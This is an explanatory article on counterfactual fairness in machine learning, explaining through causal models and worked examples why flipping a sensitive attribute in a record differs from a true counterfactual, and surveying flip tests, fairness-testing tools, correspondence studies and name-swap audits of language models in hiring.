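# Why flipping a sensitive attribute does not produce a counterfactual person, and how counterfactual data are generated instead

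## Causal models and counterfactual questions

An auditor who tests a hiring or lending model for discrimination usually wants to know whether a particular applicant would have received the same decision had their sex or race been different. Sex and race are examples of *sensitive attributes*, recorded characteristics on which a decision should not depend. The question is counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen. To answer it, the auditor would like to run the model on a *counterfactual record*, the record the same person would have had if the attribute had been different. Nobody has observed this record, so someone has to construct it using assumptions about how sex or race influences the other entries. Causal models are a way to write down those assumptions.

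American courts ask much the same question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". The judges used an example to show why the question concerns individuals rather than groups. Suppose an employer keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps any white worker in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile then loses a job that a white worker with the same ranking keeps, and the employer cannot cure this by hiring another black worker later. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court worded the test more briefly: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

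It is less clear what counts as one thing. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) imagine a researcher, Clara, whose university grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It turned down Clara and Mike, who each have 12, and gave tenure to Vincent, who has 18. If Mike is the right comparison, Clara has no case. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood tends to reduce female academics' publications, so as a man she might have had a record more like Vincent's. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not call either comparison wrong. The choice between them depends on how Clara's sex affected her publication record, which the record alone does not show.

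### Equations, graph and background factors

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its causes and from *background factors*, which are unrecorded causes that the model does not explain. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) represents such a model as a triple (U, V, F), where V is the set of recorded variables, U is the set of background factors, and F is the set of functions that produce the variables in V. No variable in V influences anything in U.

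Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and no bearing on any real labour market. The record of a job applicant has three entries: a sensitive attribute A, which is either 0 or 1; years of schooling, E; and yearly income, I, in thousands. The equations are

E = 12 + 2A + U_E

I = 5 + 2E + 3A + U_I

Belonging to group 1 adds two years of schooling. Each year of schooling adds 2 thousand to income, and belonging to group 1 adds another 3 thousand independently of schooling. U_E stands for everything else that affects how long a person stays in school, such as an illness at sixteen or parents who insisted on university, and U_I stands for everything else that affects income. The attribute A has no causes in the model. We also assume that U_E and U_I vary independently of A and of each other, so no unrecorded common cause links A to the rest of the record. An attribute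 that meets both conditions is a *root attribute*.

The equals sign in these equations has a direction. Income depends on schooling, but not the reverse, even though ordinary algebra would let anyone rearrange the second equation to put E on the left. A graph shows the direction with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. The applicant example has the arrows A → E, A → I and E → I. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Causal Models* (2018) points out that the graph contains less information than the equations, since it shows which variables depend on which but not by how much. Leaving out an arrow from I to E is also a claim about the world, and someone who disagrees with it would draw a different graph.

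Schooling and income are both *downstream features* of A (often called descendants), meaning that A influences them directly or through other features. Schooling is also a *mediator*, because part of A's influence on income passes through it. If the record included the applicant's year of birth, that feature would not be downstream of A, so it would be the same whichever group the applicant belonged to.

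Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes background factors as conditions for which the model encodes no explanatory mechanism; once they have values, the equations determine everything else. In the applicant example, the model represents each person by values of A, U_E and U_I. Two applicants with the same three values would have identical records. All the uncertainty in the model comes from not knowing the background factors, and a probability distribution over them yields a probability distribution over records.

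The same U_E appears in the schooling equation whether A is 0 or 1, so the model assumes that whatever put an applicant a year above the norm in one group would have put them exactly a year above the norm in the other. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, remarks that even experts can overlook how much an equation of this form assumes. The circumstances that keep a boy in school might differ from those that keep a girl there, and a model that allowed for this would need a separate background factor for each group.

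An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causal Models* explains this with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame. If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, that person determines the flame's height, whatever the position of the knob. The meat cooks according to the new flame, and the knob stays where it was. In the same way, do(E = 16) in the applicant example would replace the schooling equation with E = 16. Income would respond but A would not, because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows.

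### Conditioning, intervening and asking about one person

With the model in hand, the question of what difference group membership makes to income turns out to be at least three questions. The plainest is what members of the other group are like:

P(I | A = 1)

This is the distribution of income among people whose record has A = 1. Statisticians call selecting records in this way *conditioning*. It requires no causal model, so it cannot separate the effect of group membership from other ways the members differ from everyone else.

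An *intervention* asks what would happen if people were assigned to the group:

P(I | do(A = 1))

Now A is 1 for everyone, including people who actually belong to group 0, and the equations then produce schooling and income. (Whether anything could count as assigning a person to a race is disputed.) In the applicant example, the two formulas give the same distribution because A is a root attribute, but this does not hold in general.

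*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which the two differ greatly. The sensitive attribute is a past conviction, which some US states forbid employers to hold against an applicant. The employer hires 20% of men without a conviction and 6% of men with one; for women the rates are 5% and 1%. Within each sex, then, a conviction cuts the chance of being hired by more than two thirds. Yet the employer hires 5.95% of all applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so an auditor who only conditions on conviction would conclude that it hardly matters. The overall rates are close because 99% of men and 1% of women in this population have a conviction, and the employer's strong preference for men almost cancels its preference for applicants without convictions. If a coin toss decided who had a conviction, the employer would hire 3.5% of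 people with one and 12.5% of people without. Sex influences both conviction and hiring here, which the definition of a root attribute rules out.

Neither formula mentions any particular applicant. The auditor's question was about a person with a known record, and it needs a third expression, the *counterfactual*:

P(I_{A←1} | A = 0, E = e, I = i)

The formula gives the probability of each level of income for this applicant had A been 1, given that A was in fact 0 and that the applicant's schooling and income were in fact e and i. The values to the right of the bar are evidence about the actual person, and the subscript A←1 describes the altered situation, so A can have both values without contradiction.

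The actual and counterfactual applicant share the same background factors. The applicant keeps their own U_E and U_I, the same illness at sixteen and the same insistent parents, while A changes and the downstream features change with it. In this sense, the counterfactual concerns the same person rather than a typical member of group 1. The record usually does not list U_E and U_I, so we have to infer them from what it does list, a step called *abduction*.

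Pearl illustrates the difference between learning a fact and altering one with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". When people evaluate the first sentence, they keep the fact that Kennedy died. For the second, they imagine history with Oswald refraining and no longer assume the death, because it was a consequence of what Oswald did. Similarly, an applicant's actual schooling and income are good evidence about the applicant's background factors, but they are consequences of A and might have been different if A had been.

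In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals. Information from one level is not in general enough to answer questions at a higher level. Observational data, however plentiful, cannot answer questions about interventions without causal assumptions. Experiments, in turn, are not in general enough to answer counterfactual questions. A randomised drug trial, for example, measures how many patients recover with the drug and how many recover without it. It cannot measure what fraction of those who recovered on the drug would have recovered anyway, because nobody can go back and observe the same patients without the drug. Similarly, even a perfect experiment on group membership, if one made sense, would show the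 range of incomes under do(A = 1) but not where in that range this applicant's income would have fallen.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the auditor's question into a requirement on a predictive model. They call a predictor Ŷ *counterfactually fair* if, for any person with features X = x and attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

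for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A could take. A is the sensitive attribute, a its actual value and a′ an alternative. X covers the other recorded features, which in the applicant example are schooling and income, and x is what this person's record shows for them. U is the set of background factors. Ŷ is the model's prediction, as distinct from Y, the outcome that the model tries to predict. The subscript A←a′ is an instruction to set A to a′, recompute every downstream feature with the person's background factors unchanged, and only then make the prediction.

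Both sides have the same expression to the right of the bar, so both concern the same person (strictly, anyone with that record), and only the subscript differs. Kusner and colleagues warn against reading the formula as a comparison between different people with the same X. The formula uses probabilities because a record may fit several values of U and because some predictors are partly random. For a model that computes a single score from the record, the left side reduces to the score the person actually received. The formula then requires that every counterfactual record compatible with what is known about that person would have received the same score.

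*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the original notation more explicit by putting U = u into the condition and writing the predictor's input as the recomputed features together with the new value of A. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to turn the definition into audit statistics. The auditor generates a counterfactual for each person in a dataset and counts how many decisions change. The positive switch rate is the share of originally negative decisions that become positive, and the negative switch rate is the share of originally positive decisions that become negative.

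Counterfactual fairness differs from *demographic parity*, under which the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Demographic parity involves only conditioning, so anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check it. Two groups can have the same distribution of scores even though many individuals would have scored quite differently had they belonged to the other group. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, wrote the 2024 note to rebut a published claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Counterfactual fairness also does not require accurate predictions, since a lender that gave every applicant the same score would satisfy it.

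A less trivial way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to predict only from things that A does not influence. In the applicant example, that excludes schooling and income and leaves U_E and U_I, which the modeller would have to infer. A model can use a feature that A influences only if the feature's dependence on A cancels out of the prediction. Kusner and colleagues give an example in which an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by the colour of the car and ignores race, members of that race pay more than they would have paid had they been of another race, so the pricing is not counterfactually fair. If the insurer instead fits a linear model to both colour and race, the race term removes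 race's contribution to the choice of colour, and what is left reflects aggressiveness. This pricing is counterfactually fair even though it uses race.

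## Why a flipped record describes someone else

Working out a counterfactual record requires a causal model, which many auditors do not have. A simpler test requires only the model under audit. The auditor changes the entry for race or sex in an applicant's record, leaves every other entry alone and checks whether the decision changes. The edited record is called a *flipped record*. If race or sex influenced any of the other entries, the flipped record is generally not the one this applicant would have had with a different race or sex, even though the edit looks like a literal application of the Supreme Court's "change one thing at a time".

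### The argument

The reasoning has four premises.

1. A person's counterfactual record comes from setting A to the other value, keeping the person's background factors and letting the remaining equations run.
2. Some of the recorded features are downstream of A.
3. For this person, at least one of those features comes out different when the equations run with the new value of A.
4. A flipped record keeps the old value of every feature except A.

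It follows that the flipped record and the counterfactual record disagree in at least one entry.

Premise 4 only defines flipping. Premise 1 specifies what "everything else the same" means. Kusner and colleagues describe their criterion as changing A while holding constant whatever does not causally depend on A. Background factors and features such as year of birth are therefore held constant, but schooling and income are not.

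This qualification is easy to overlook. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), explains counterfactual fairness with a loan applicant who should get the same decision whatever their race or gender, "provided all other attributes remain constant". But the formula directly below, a version of the one in the 2017 definition, requires recomputing whatever depends on the changed attribute.

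Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give the example of a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 who applies for a loan. If we change only his gender and ignore the connections between features, his counterpart is a 27-year-old woman with the same income. But gender influences job opportunities, so she would probably have a different income. They add that ignoring these connections would make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, similarly warn that asking what would have happened to a male university applicant if he had been a woman requires adjusting the other attributes that his sex affected.

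Premises 2 and 3 are claims about the world, and they can be false for a particular dataset. Someone who thinks sex has no influence on schooling or income can accept the flipped record as the counterfactual one, but that view is itself a strong causal claim. An auditor who reads a flipped record as a counterfactual is therefore assuming a causal model whose graph has no arrows from A to the rest of the record.

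### The applicant's three records

In the applicant example, schooling is E = 12 + 2A + U_E and income, in thousands, is I = 5 + 2E + 3A + U_I. Suppose a member of group 0 has 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand. The schooling equation gives U_E = 13 − 12 = 1, and the income equation gives U_I = 32 − 5 − 26 = 1. This person stayed in school a year longer than the schooling equation predicts for group 0, and earns a thousand more than the income equation predicts for someone in group 0 with that much schooling.

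Setting A to 1 while keeping both background factors the same gives schooling of 12 + 2 + 1 = 15 and income of 5 + 30 + 3 + 1 = 39.

The flipped record has A = 1, E = 13 and I = 32. The equations produce these values only if U_E = 13 − 12 − 2 = −1 and U_I = 32 − 5 − 26 − 3 = −2. The record therefore fits someone in group 1 who left school a year early by that group's standard and earns two thousand less than the equation predicts. If the actual applicant's extra year came from parents who insisted on university, the person in the flipped record either did not have such parents or had them but left school early for another reason, such as falling ill at sixteen.

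Suppose a lender computes the score 2E + I.

| Record | A | E | I | U_E | U_I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 13 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 58 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 15 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 69 |
| Flipped | 1 | 13 | 32 | −1 | −2 | 58 |

The flip test shows no difference, but the applicant would have scored 11 points more as a member of group 1. Four of those points come from two additional years of schooling, each worth two points, and seven from the higher income. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 65, the applicant would be denied a loan that they would have received in group 1.

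One could also arrive at the flipped record without changing the background factors, by keeping U_E and U_I at 1, setting A to 1, and overriding the equations for schooling and income to fix them at 13 and 32. The person is then the same, but somebody has prevented group membership from affecting their schooling or income. An auditor may have good reason to ask how the lender's model would respond in that situation, since it isolates the model's direct use of A, but that is a different question from what the applicant's record would have been if only A had been different.

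### When the two records coincide

Write X for the recorded features other than A, x for their actual values and u for the person's background factors. The flipped record is the counterfactual record exactly when

X_{A←a′}(u) = x

that is, when every feature keeps its value after A changes to a′ and the equations run. If the record is compatible with several values of u, the equality has to hold for all of them.

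The simplest way to guarantee this for everybody is for A to have no descendants, or downstream features, in the record. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, prove a similar result about how to advise people whom a model has rejected. Some methods search for a small edit to the person's record that would change the decision, then recommend that the person make that change. The paper shows that intervening on only the edited features produces the edited record, in general, if and only if those features have no descendants. The proof does not depend on what the features are, so it applies to race or sex as much as to salary, provided one accepts an intervention on them.

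Their loan example shows how large the gap can be. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, and the applicant's total is $200,000. If only the salary changed, it would have to rise to $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance and bring the total to $225,000.

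The theorem includes the words "in general" because there are exceptions. Suppose group membership directly lowered income by 4 thousand instead of raising it by 3. Moving the applicant to group 1 would then add 4 thousand through schooling and subtract 4 thousand directly. A record that listed only income would be correct after a flip, even though income is downstream of A. If the record also listed schooling, the flipped version would be wrong, because the applicant's schooling would have changed.

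When features are coarse, a flipped record can match the counterfactual for some people but not for others. If the record shows only whether the applicant has at least 16 years of schooling, someone with U_E = 5 would have 17 years in group 0 and 19 in group 1, so the entry is "yes" either way. Someone with U_E = 3 would have 15 years in group 0 and 17 in group 1, so the flipped record is wrong because it leaves the schooling entry unchanged.

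For an audit, the two records only need to agree on the features the model uses. A model that uses only A and year of birth can be tested by flipping A, whatever else the file contains. Whether one entry can change alone depends on which other entries it affects. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) edits training examples to find out which of them make a model unfair. Its method changes an example's label alone, because nothing else in the training data depends on the label. When it changes the sensitive attribute, which can affect the other features, it also maps those features to values suited to the new group.

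### Errors in both directions

The lender's score passed a flip test that it should have failed. The opposite mistake is also possible, and the red car example of Kusner and colleagues produces both. Let X be a driver's taste for red cars, U aggressiveness and Y the accident rate, with

X = aA + bU

Y = cU

Here a, b and c are non-zero constants (a is a coefficient, not a value of A). A and U are independent, with variances v_A and v_U.

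Suppose the insurer predicts Y from X alone, using least squares. The slope of the fitted line is

λ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = bc·v_U / (a²v_A + b²v_U)

which is not zero. The predictor does not read A, so flipping A leaves the prediction unchanged and the predictor passes. In the counterfactual, however, moving A from 0 to 1 with U fixed raises X by a, and the prediction changes by λa. The predictor is counterfactually unfair.

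Now let the insurer fit a linear predictor to both X and A. Rearranging the first equation gives U = (X − aA)/b, and substituting this into the second gives

Y = (c/b)X − (ac/b)A

The relation holds without error, so least squares recovers exactly these coefficients and the prediction equals cU. When A changes from 0 to 1 and X changes in response, the first term rises by ac/b and the second falls by ac/b. The prediction stays the same, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. A flip changes A but leaves X fixed, so only the second term changes. The prediction then moves by −ac/b, and the fair predictor fails the flip test.

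If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, and accidents are measured as departures from the average, the fitted predictor is 3X − 6A. A driver with A = 0 and U = 1 has X = 1 and a prediction of 3. As a member of the other race, this driver would have had X = 3, and the prediction would still have been 9 − 6 = 3. The flipped record has A = 1 and X = 1, so its prediction is −3. That record describes a driver with U = −1, who is unusually cautious and therefore likes red cars less than is usual in that group. The predictor correctly gives this driver a lower accident rate than the original, more aggressive driver. An auditor who attributes the drop of 6 to racial discrimination has compared two different people with the same X.

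It would be a mistake to conclude that adding A to a model makes it fair. The cancellation works here because race has no effect on accidents. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts arrests in order to allocate police. Segregated housing makes a resident's neighbourhood X depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there, so X now influences Y:

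Y = cU + dX

Here U stands for the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that affect both where someone lives and how likely they are to be arrested. A linear predictor fitted to X and A reproduces Y exactly, including the part that comes from race by way of the neighbourhood. Its formula is

Ŷ = (c/b + d)X − (ac/b)A

In the counterfactual, the prediction changes by ad, so the predictor is unfair. A flip changes it by −ac/b, which has the opposite sign if all the constants are positive. With the earlier numbers and d = 1, moving to group 1 would raise the resident's predicted arrests by 2, but flipping the record lowers the prediction by 6. The auditor would correctly conclude that something is wrong but misidentify which group is harmed.

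Even the insurance predictor might not be fair if U could take a different value for each race. Silva points out that a predictor such as X − A could then have the same distribution in both groups but still differ between a person and their counterfactual.

### Implausible records and wrong records

Critics of flipping often also object that it produces people who hardly exist. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give the example of a man who concludes that as a woman he would be "190cm tall and weigh 85 kg". Changing only gender can turn a typical man into a very unusual woman. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, raise the same objection about lending. Because American housing is segregated, changing an applicant's race but not their zip code can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the population.

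This is a problem for an audit because such records are rare or absent in a model's training data, so its output on them may be erratic and have little to do with how it treats actual applicants. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, suspect that their work had this problem. They tried to reduce the influence of race on a neural network's predictions by shifting its internal activations along a direction that represents race. To find the direction, they compared activations on pairs of records. In one set of pairs, only race differed, while in the other, a language model had also changed the features it judged race to affect.

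Directions learned from flipped pairs reduced the measured effect of race in three of four tests, by 0.089 to 0.154 in predicted probability, but increased it by 0.165 in the fourth. Accuracy fell by as much as 5.5 percentage points. Directions learned from the other pairs reduced the effect in all four tests, by a smaller 0.018 to 0.088, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Anderson and colleagues think that the flipped directions may partly represent how unusual the flipped records are, rather than race. The two sets of pairs also differed in size and filtering, so the comparison does not confirm this explanation.

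Implausibility is a separate fault from the one in the four-premise argument, and a record can have either without the other. The flipped applicant's record shows 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand. If U_E typically varies by two years and U_I by three thousand, values of −1 and −2 are ordinary. Group 1 contains plenty of people with this record, and no check for unusual combinations would reject it, but it is wrong about this applicant's schooling by two years and income by 7 thousand.

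A correct counterfactual can also look unusual. An applicant in group 0 with U_E = 6 has 18 years of schooling and would have had 20 in group 1. The counterfactual record is rare for group 1 because the applicant's schooling is already unusually long for group 0. A filter that kept only typical records would discard it.

Popoola and Sheppard's remedy shows why plausibility is not enough. They replace the flipped record with the record of a real person from the other group who has the same repayment outcome and the most similar financial features, such as income and credit score. A real person's record is certainly possible, and the zip code now comes from someone who lives there. But if group membership influenced income, matching on income repeats the flip's error of keeping income the same. In group 1, the closest match to our applicant's schooling and income would be a person with 13 years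 of schooling, an income of about 32 thousand, and background factors close to −1 and −2. Popoola and Sheppard explicitly do not claim causal validity for their matches. They want to test whether a model reasons in the same way about people with similar finances, and matching may suit that purpose.

### Why dropping the attribute does not help

An alternative to changing A in the record is to remove it. Kusner and colleagues call this approach *fairness through unawareness*, which counts a model as fair as long as it does not explicitly use the sensitive attribute. Employers follow the same idea when they strip names and other personal details from applications, and *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes anonymisation as a common response to concerns about fairness in hiring.

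The lender's score already satisfies this criterion because its formula, 2E + I, does not contain A. Yet the applicant would have scored 11 points more in the other group, because A affected their schooling and income, which the formula does contain. The insurer who looked only at the colour of the car also satisfied the criterion, but leaving race out made the prices unfair.

The usual explanation is that other features act as *proxies*, meaning they correlate with the missing attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of names on résumés and browsing histories, which can each reveal gender. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that in images, a tie or a dress still carries information about a person's sex even if every face is blurred. When A is a root attribute, a correlation between A and another feature normally arises because A influenced that feature,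 unless the way people entered the dataset created the correlation. The proxies are then downstream of A, so a model that relies on them will usually treat a person and their counterfactual differently, even if it never infers anyone's race or sex.

Kusner and colleagues used data from a survey of 21,790 American law students to compare two models that predict first-year grades. One used every variable, including race and sex, and the other, the unaware model, used only the entrance exam score and the earlier grade-point average. They then fitted a causal model, treated it as true, and used it to generate counterfactual students. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, though the unaware model came somewhat closer to fairness. Changing sex made almost no difference to either, because sex had very little influence on exam scores or grades in the causal model. For sex, then, a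 flipped record and a counterfactual record nearly agree in these data.

A flip test cannot detect any of this in an unaware model, which does not take the sensitive attribute as input. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) gives the example of a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience, both of which correlate with gender in the paper's synthetic data. If an auditor adds a gender column and flips it, no applicant's decision changes, because the model does not use that column. A company that removes the attribute from its model will therefore always pass a flip test, however the model uses the remaining features.

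Removing the downstream features along with the attribute would guarantee counterfactual fairness. Silva calls this approach diametrically opposite to unawareness, which removes only the attribute, and objects to a paper that confused the two. But removing the downstream features may leave nothing to predict from. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had affected both the exam scores and the grades of the law students, so they could not use the scores or grades directly.

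Removing A also discards information that a fair predictor may need. In the insurance example with a = 2 and b = 1, an insurer who knows only that X = 1 cannot tell an aggressive driver with A = 0 and U = 1 from a cautious one with A = 1 and U = −1, so the insurer has to charge them the same price.

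## What a flip test measures

A flipped record usually describes someone other than the applicant, but it is still a valid input to the model under audit. If the auditor submits the same file twice and changes only the entry for A, any difference between the outputs comes from that entry. The difference is the *direct effect* of the attribute on the decision, the part of its influence that does not pass through the other recorded features. For a decision rule f that takes A and the other features X, the direct effect at a record x is

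f(a′, x) − f(a, x)

In the notation of interventions, a flip test compares the model's output under do(A = a′, X = x) with its output under do(A = a, X = x). Because the auditor sets every input, the result does not depend on how applicants got their schooling or income, whether an unrecorded cause links race to both, or what the auditor believes about the labour market.

### Equal treatment of equal records

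A flip test can also reveal a kind of discrimination that counterfactual fairness permits. In the applicant example, the counterfactual change from group 0 to group 1 adds 11 points to the score 2E + I for every applicant. Suppose a second lender uses the score 2E + I − 11A. The penalty exactly cancels the gain, so this score is counterfactually fair. But a flip test, which changes only A, shows that an applicant with 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand scores 58 in group 0 and 47 in group 1.

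Real people in group 1 have that record, and they could reasonably complain that the lender deducted 11 points because of their group. A defender of the penalty would reply that group membership gave them an advantage, and that their background factors are lower than those of people in group 0 with the same record. The causal model explains the disagreement but does not determine who is right. The Seventh Circuit's example in *Carson* supports the complaint, because it compares a black and a white worker with the same ranking, regardless of how race affected that ranking.

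American law often prohibits action "because of" or "on account of" a trait. Greiner (2007), in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, takes this wording to suggest a causal inquiry. The second lender's penalty is an obvious case of action because of a trait. But Black and colleagues point out that disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom do not require a causal relationship with the protected trait. A lender that ignores A and scores 2E + I passes every flip test, but it could still face such a claim if it approved far more people from one group.

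### Software that searches for failures

The direct effect can differ from one record to the next. If a lender's score is 2E + I + A(E − 14), belonging to group 1 lowers the score of an applicant with 13 years of schooling by one point and raises the score of an applicant with 16 years by two. Such effects can cancel out when averaged over many applicants. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) therefore counts changed decisions instead. Its *causal discrimination score* is the fraction of possible inputs for which changing only the attribute changes the output.

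Their program, Themis, estimates the score by drawing random values for every feature from a list of permitted ones, then trying the other values of the attribute. It stops when the margin of error is small enough:

z√(p(1 − p)/r)

Here r is the number of records so far, p is the share whose decision changed, and z depends on the desired confidence (2.58 for 99%). If p is 0.11, about 260 records give a margin of five percentage points.

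Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers trained on census or credit data, 12 of which used methods intended to prevent discrimination. One of those 12, a decision tree meant to be fair to both sexes, gave men and women the favourable output at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. Yet changing the sex entry altered its output for 11.27% of records, with changes in opposite directions almost cancelling out. Changing the race entry altered its output for 38.40% of records.

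Galhotra and colleagues also prove that, over all possible records, the causal discrimination score is at least as large as the gap between groups. Every possible record in one group can be paired with a record in the other that differs only in A. If approval rates differ by ten percentage points, the two records must receive different decisions in at least a tenth of these pairs. The proof assumes that both groups have the same mix of schooling, income and all other attributes. Real groups don't, so the gap between them can be larger than the score.

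The 11.27% likewise applies to possible records. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be unlike any in the real world. Themis can reduce this problem by working from a supplied sample of realistic records.

Testing random records is an inefficient way to find failures when failures are rare. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that starts from records in the training data. The program flips the sensitive attribute in a record, then fits a small decision tree that approximates the audited model near that record. A path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as income above a certain level. The program reverses one condition and uses a constraint solver to find a record that fits the new list. After it finds a failure, it reverses conditions that seem to matter little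 to the decision, because nearby records are likely to fail too.

In 12 comparisons, an average of 30.3% of the records this program generated failed the flip test, compared with 6.4% for Themis. For sex in one set of census data, the program found 462 failures among 1,000 records (46%), while Themis found one among 990. These percentages measure how well each program finds failures, not the share of people whom the model treats unfairly. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) replaces the solver, which is slow for complex neural networks, with an evolutionary search that also works on text.

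### Training on flipped copies

Engineers also use flipped records to train models. For each person in the training data, they add a copy with the other value of A and the same outcome, which doubles the dataset. Among people with features x and outcome y, exactly half of the records now have A = 0 and half have A = 1. If P′ denotes frequencies in the doubled data and P those in the original, then

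P′(Y = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = y | X = x)

The right side does not contain a, so the predictions of a model that learns this relation accurately do not depend on the attribute. They are the same as those of a model trained on the original data without the column for A. Training on flipped copies thus removes the direct effect of A but leaves the proxies as useful as before, and in the limit it is equivalent to fairness through unawareness.

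Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) faced this problem in *Prediction Sensitivity* when they tested a way to monitor a deployed classifier. Their measure combines how strongly each feature affects a prediction with how strongly it affects a second model's prediction of the person's group. A high value suggests that the classifier's prediction relies on features that reveal the group. To check the measure, they needed to know which predictions were unfair, so they trained another classifier on flipped copies and treated it as the fair one. They counted each disagreement between this classifier and the original as a probable violation of counterfactual fairness.

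Maughan and colleagues concede that their copies change only the sensitive attribute and leave correlated features alone. In the census data, for example, job category probably correlates with gender, so the supposedly fair classifier may discriminate through job category. The measure ranked a prediction on which the fully trained classifiers disagreed above one on which they agreed 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset and attribute. Maughan and colleagues suggest that the flawed standard of fairness may have lowered these figures. It could also have hidden mistakes, since a prediction counts as fair when both classifiers discriminate through job category.

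### Names on identical applications

A human employer who sees the same application twice will notice, so researchers compare averages instead. In a *correspondence study*, they send fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way. Applications with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Randomisation ensures that the two sets of applications are equally good on average, so the study measures the average effect of the names but doesn't show which employers discriminated.

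These studies change the name on an application but not anyone's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause under study. A researcher can change that perception, whether or not a person's race can be changed. The proposal also removes the main objection to flipping. Actual race may have influenced an applicant's schooling, but an employer's perception of race, formed while reading the application, cannot alter schooling already completed. Perceived race therefore affects nothing else on the application, so the same application with the other name is the correct counterfactual.

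The argument depends on when the perception occurs. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment naturally begins when the decision-maker under study first perceives the trait. Suppose a promotion board reads an employee's file, which includes a supervisor's ratings. The ratings existed before the board saw the file, so a study of the board can hold them fixed. Holding them fixed in a study of the supervisor would hide any bias they contain, because the supervisor knew the employee's race when writing them. Flipping the employee's race in the board's file therefore measures only discrimination by the board and leaves any bias in the supervisor's ratings unmeasured.

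A more practical objection is that names convey more than race. An employer might infer from a name that an applicant comes from a poor family, or guess their age, since first names go in and out of fashion. If a decision score changes by r when perceived race changes and by c when perceived class changes, and the name changes both, the study measures r + c. An employer who reacts only to class would still reject more applicants with distinctively black names, and a researcher who attributed the whole gap to race would be wrong about the cause.

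Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class. According to a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, white applicants with addresses in richer, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods received more callbacks, and black applicants gained no more from such addresses than white applicants did. If employers had been marking down black names mainly because they suggested poverty, a good address should have helped black applicants more, since it would have corrected that impression. This evidence is indirect and concerns employers in two cities about twenty years ago. Researchers can deal with age more easily by stating it on the application.

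### Name swaps in language models

An auditor can give a language model the same résumé under two names and compare its decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, all released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs, answering only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names, one typical of black Americans and one of white Americans.

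The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose white-sounding names more often by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured black-sounding names by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest of these gaps.

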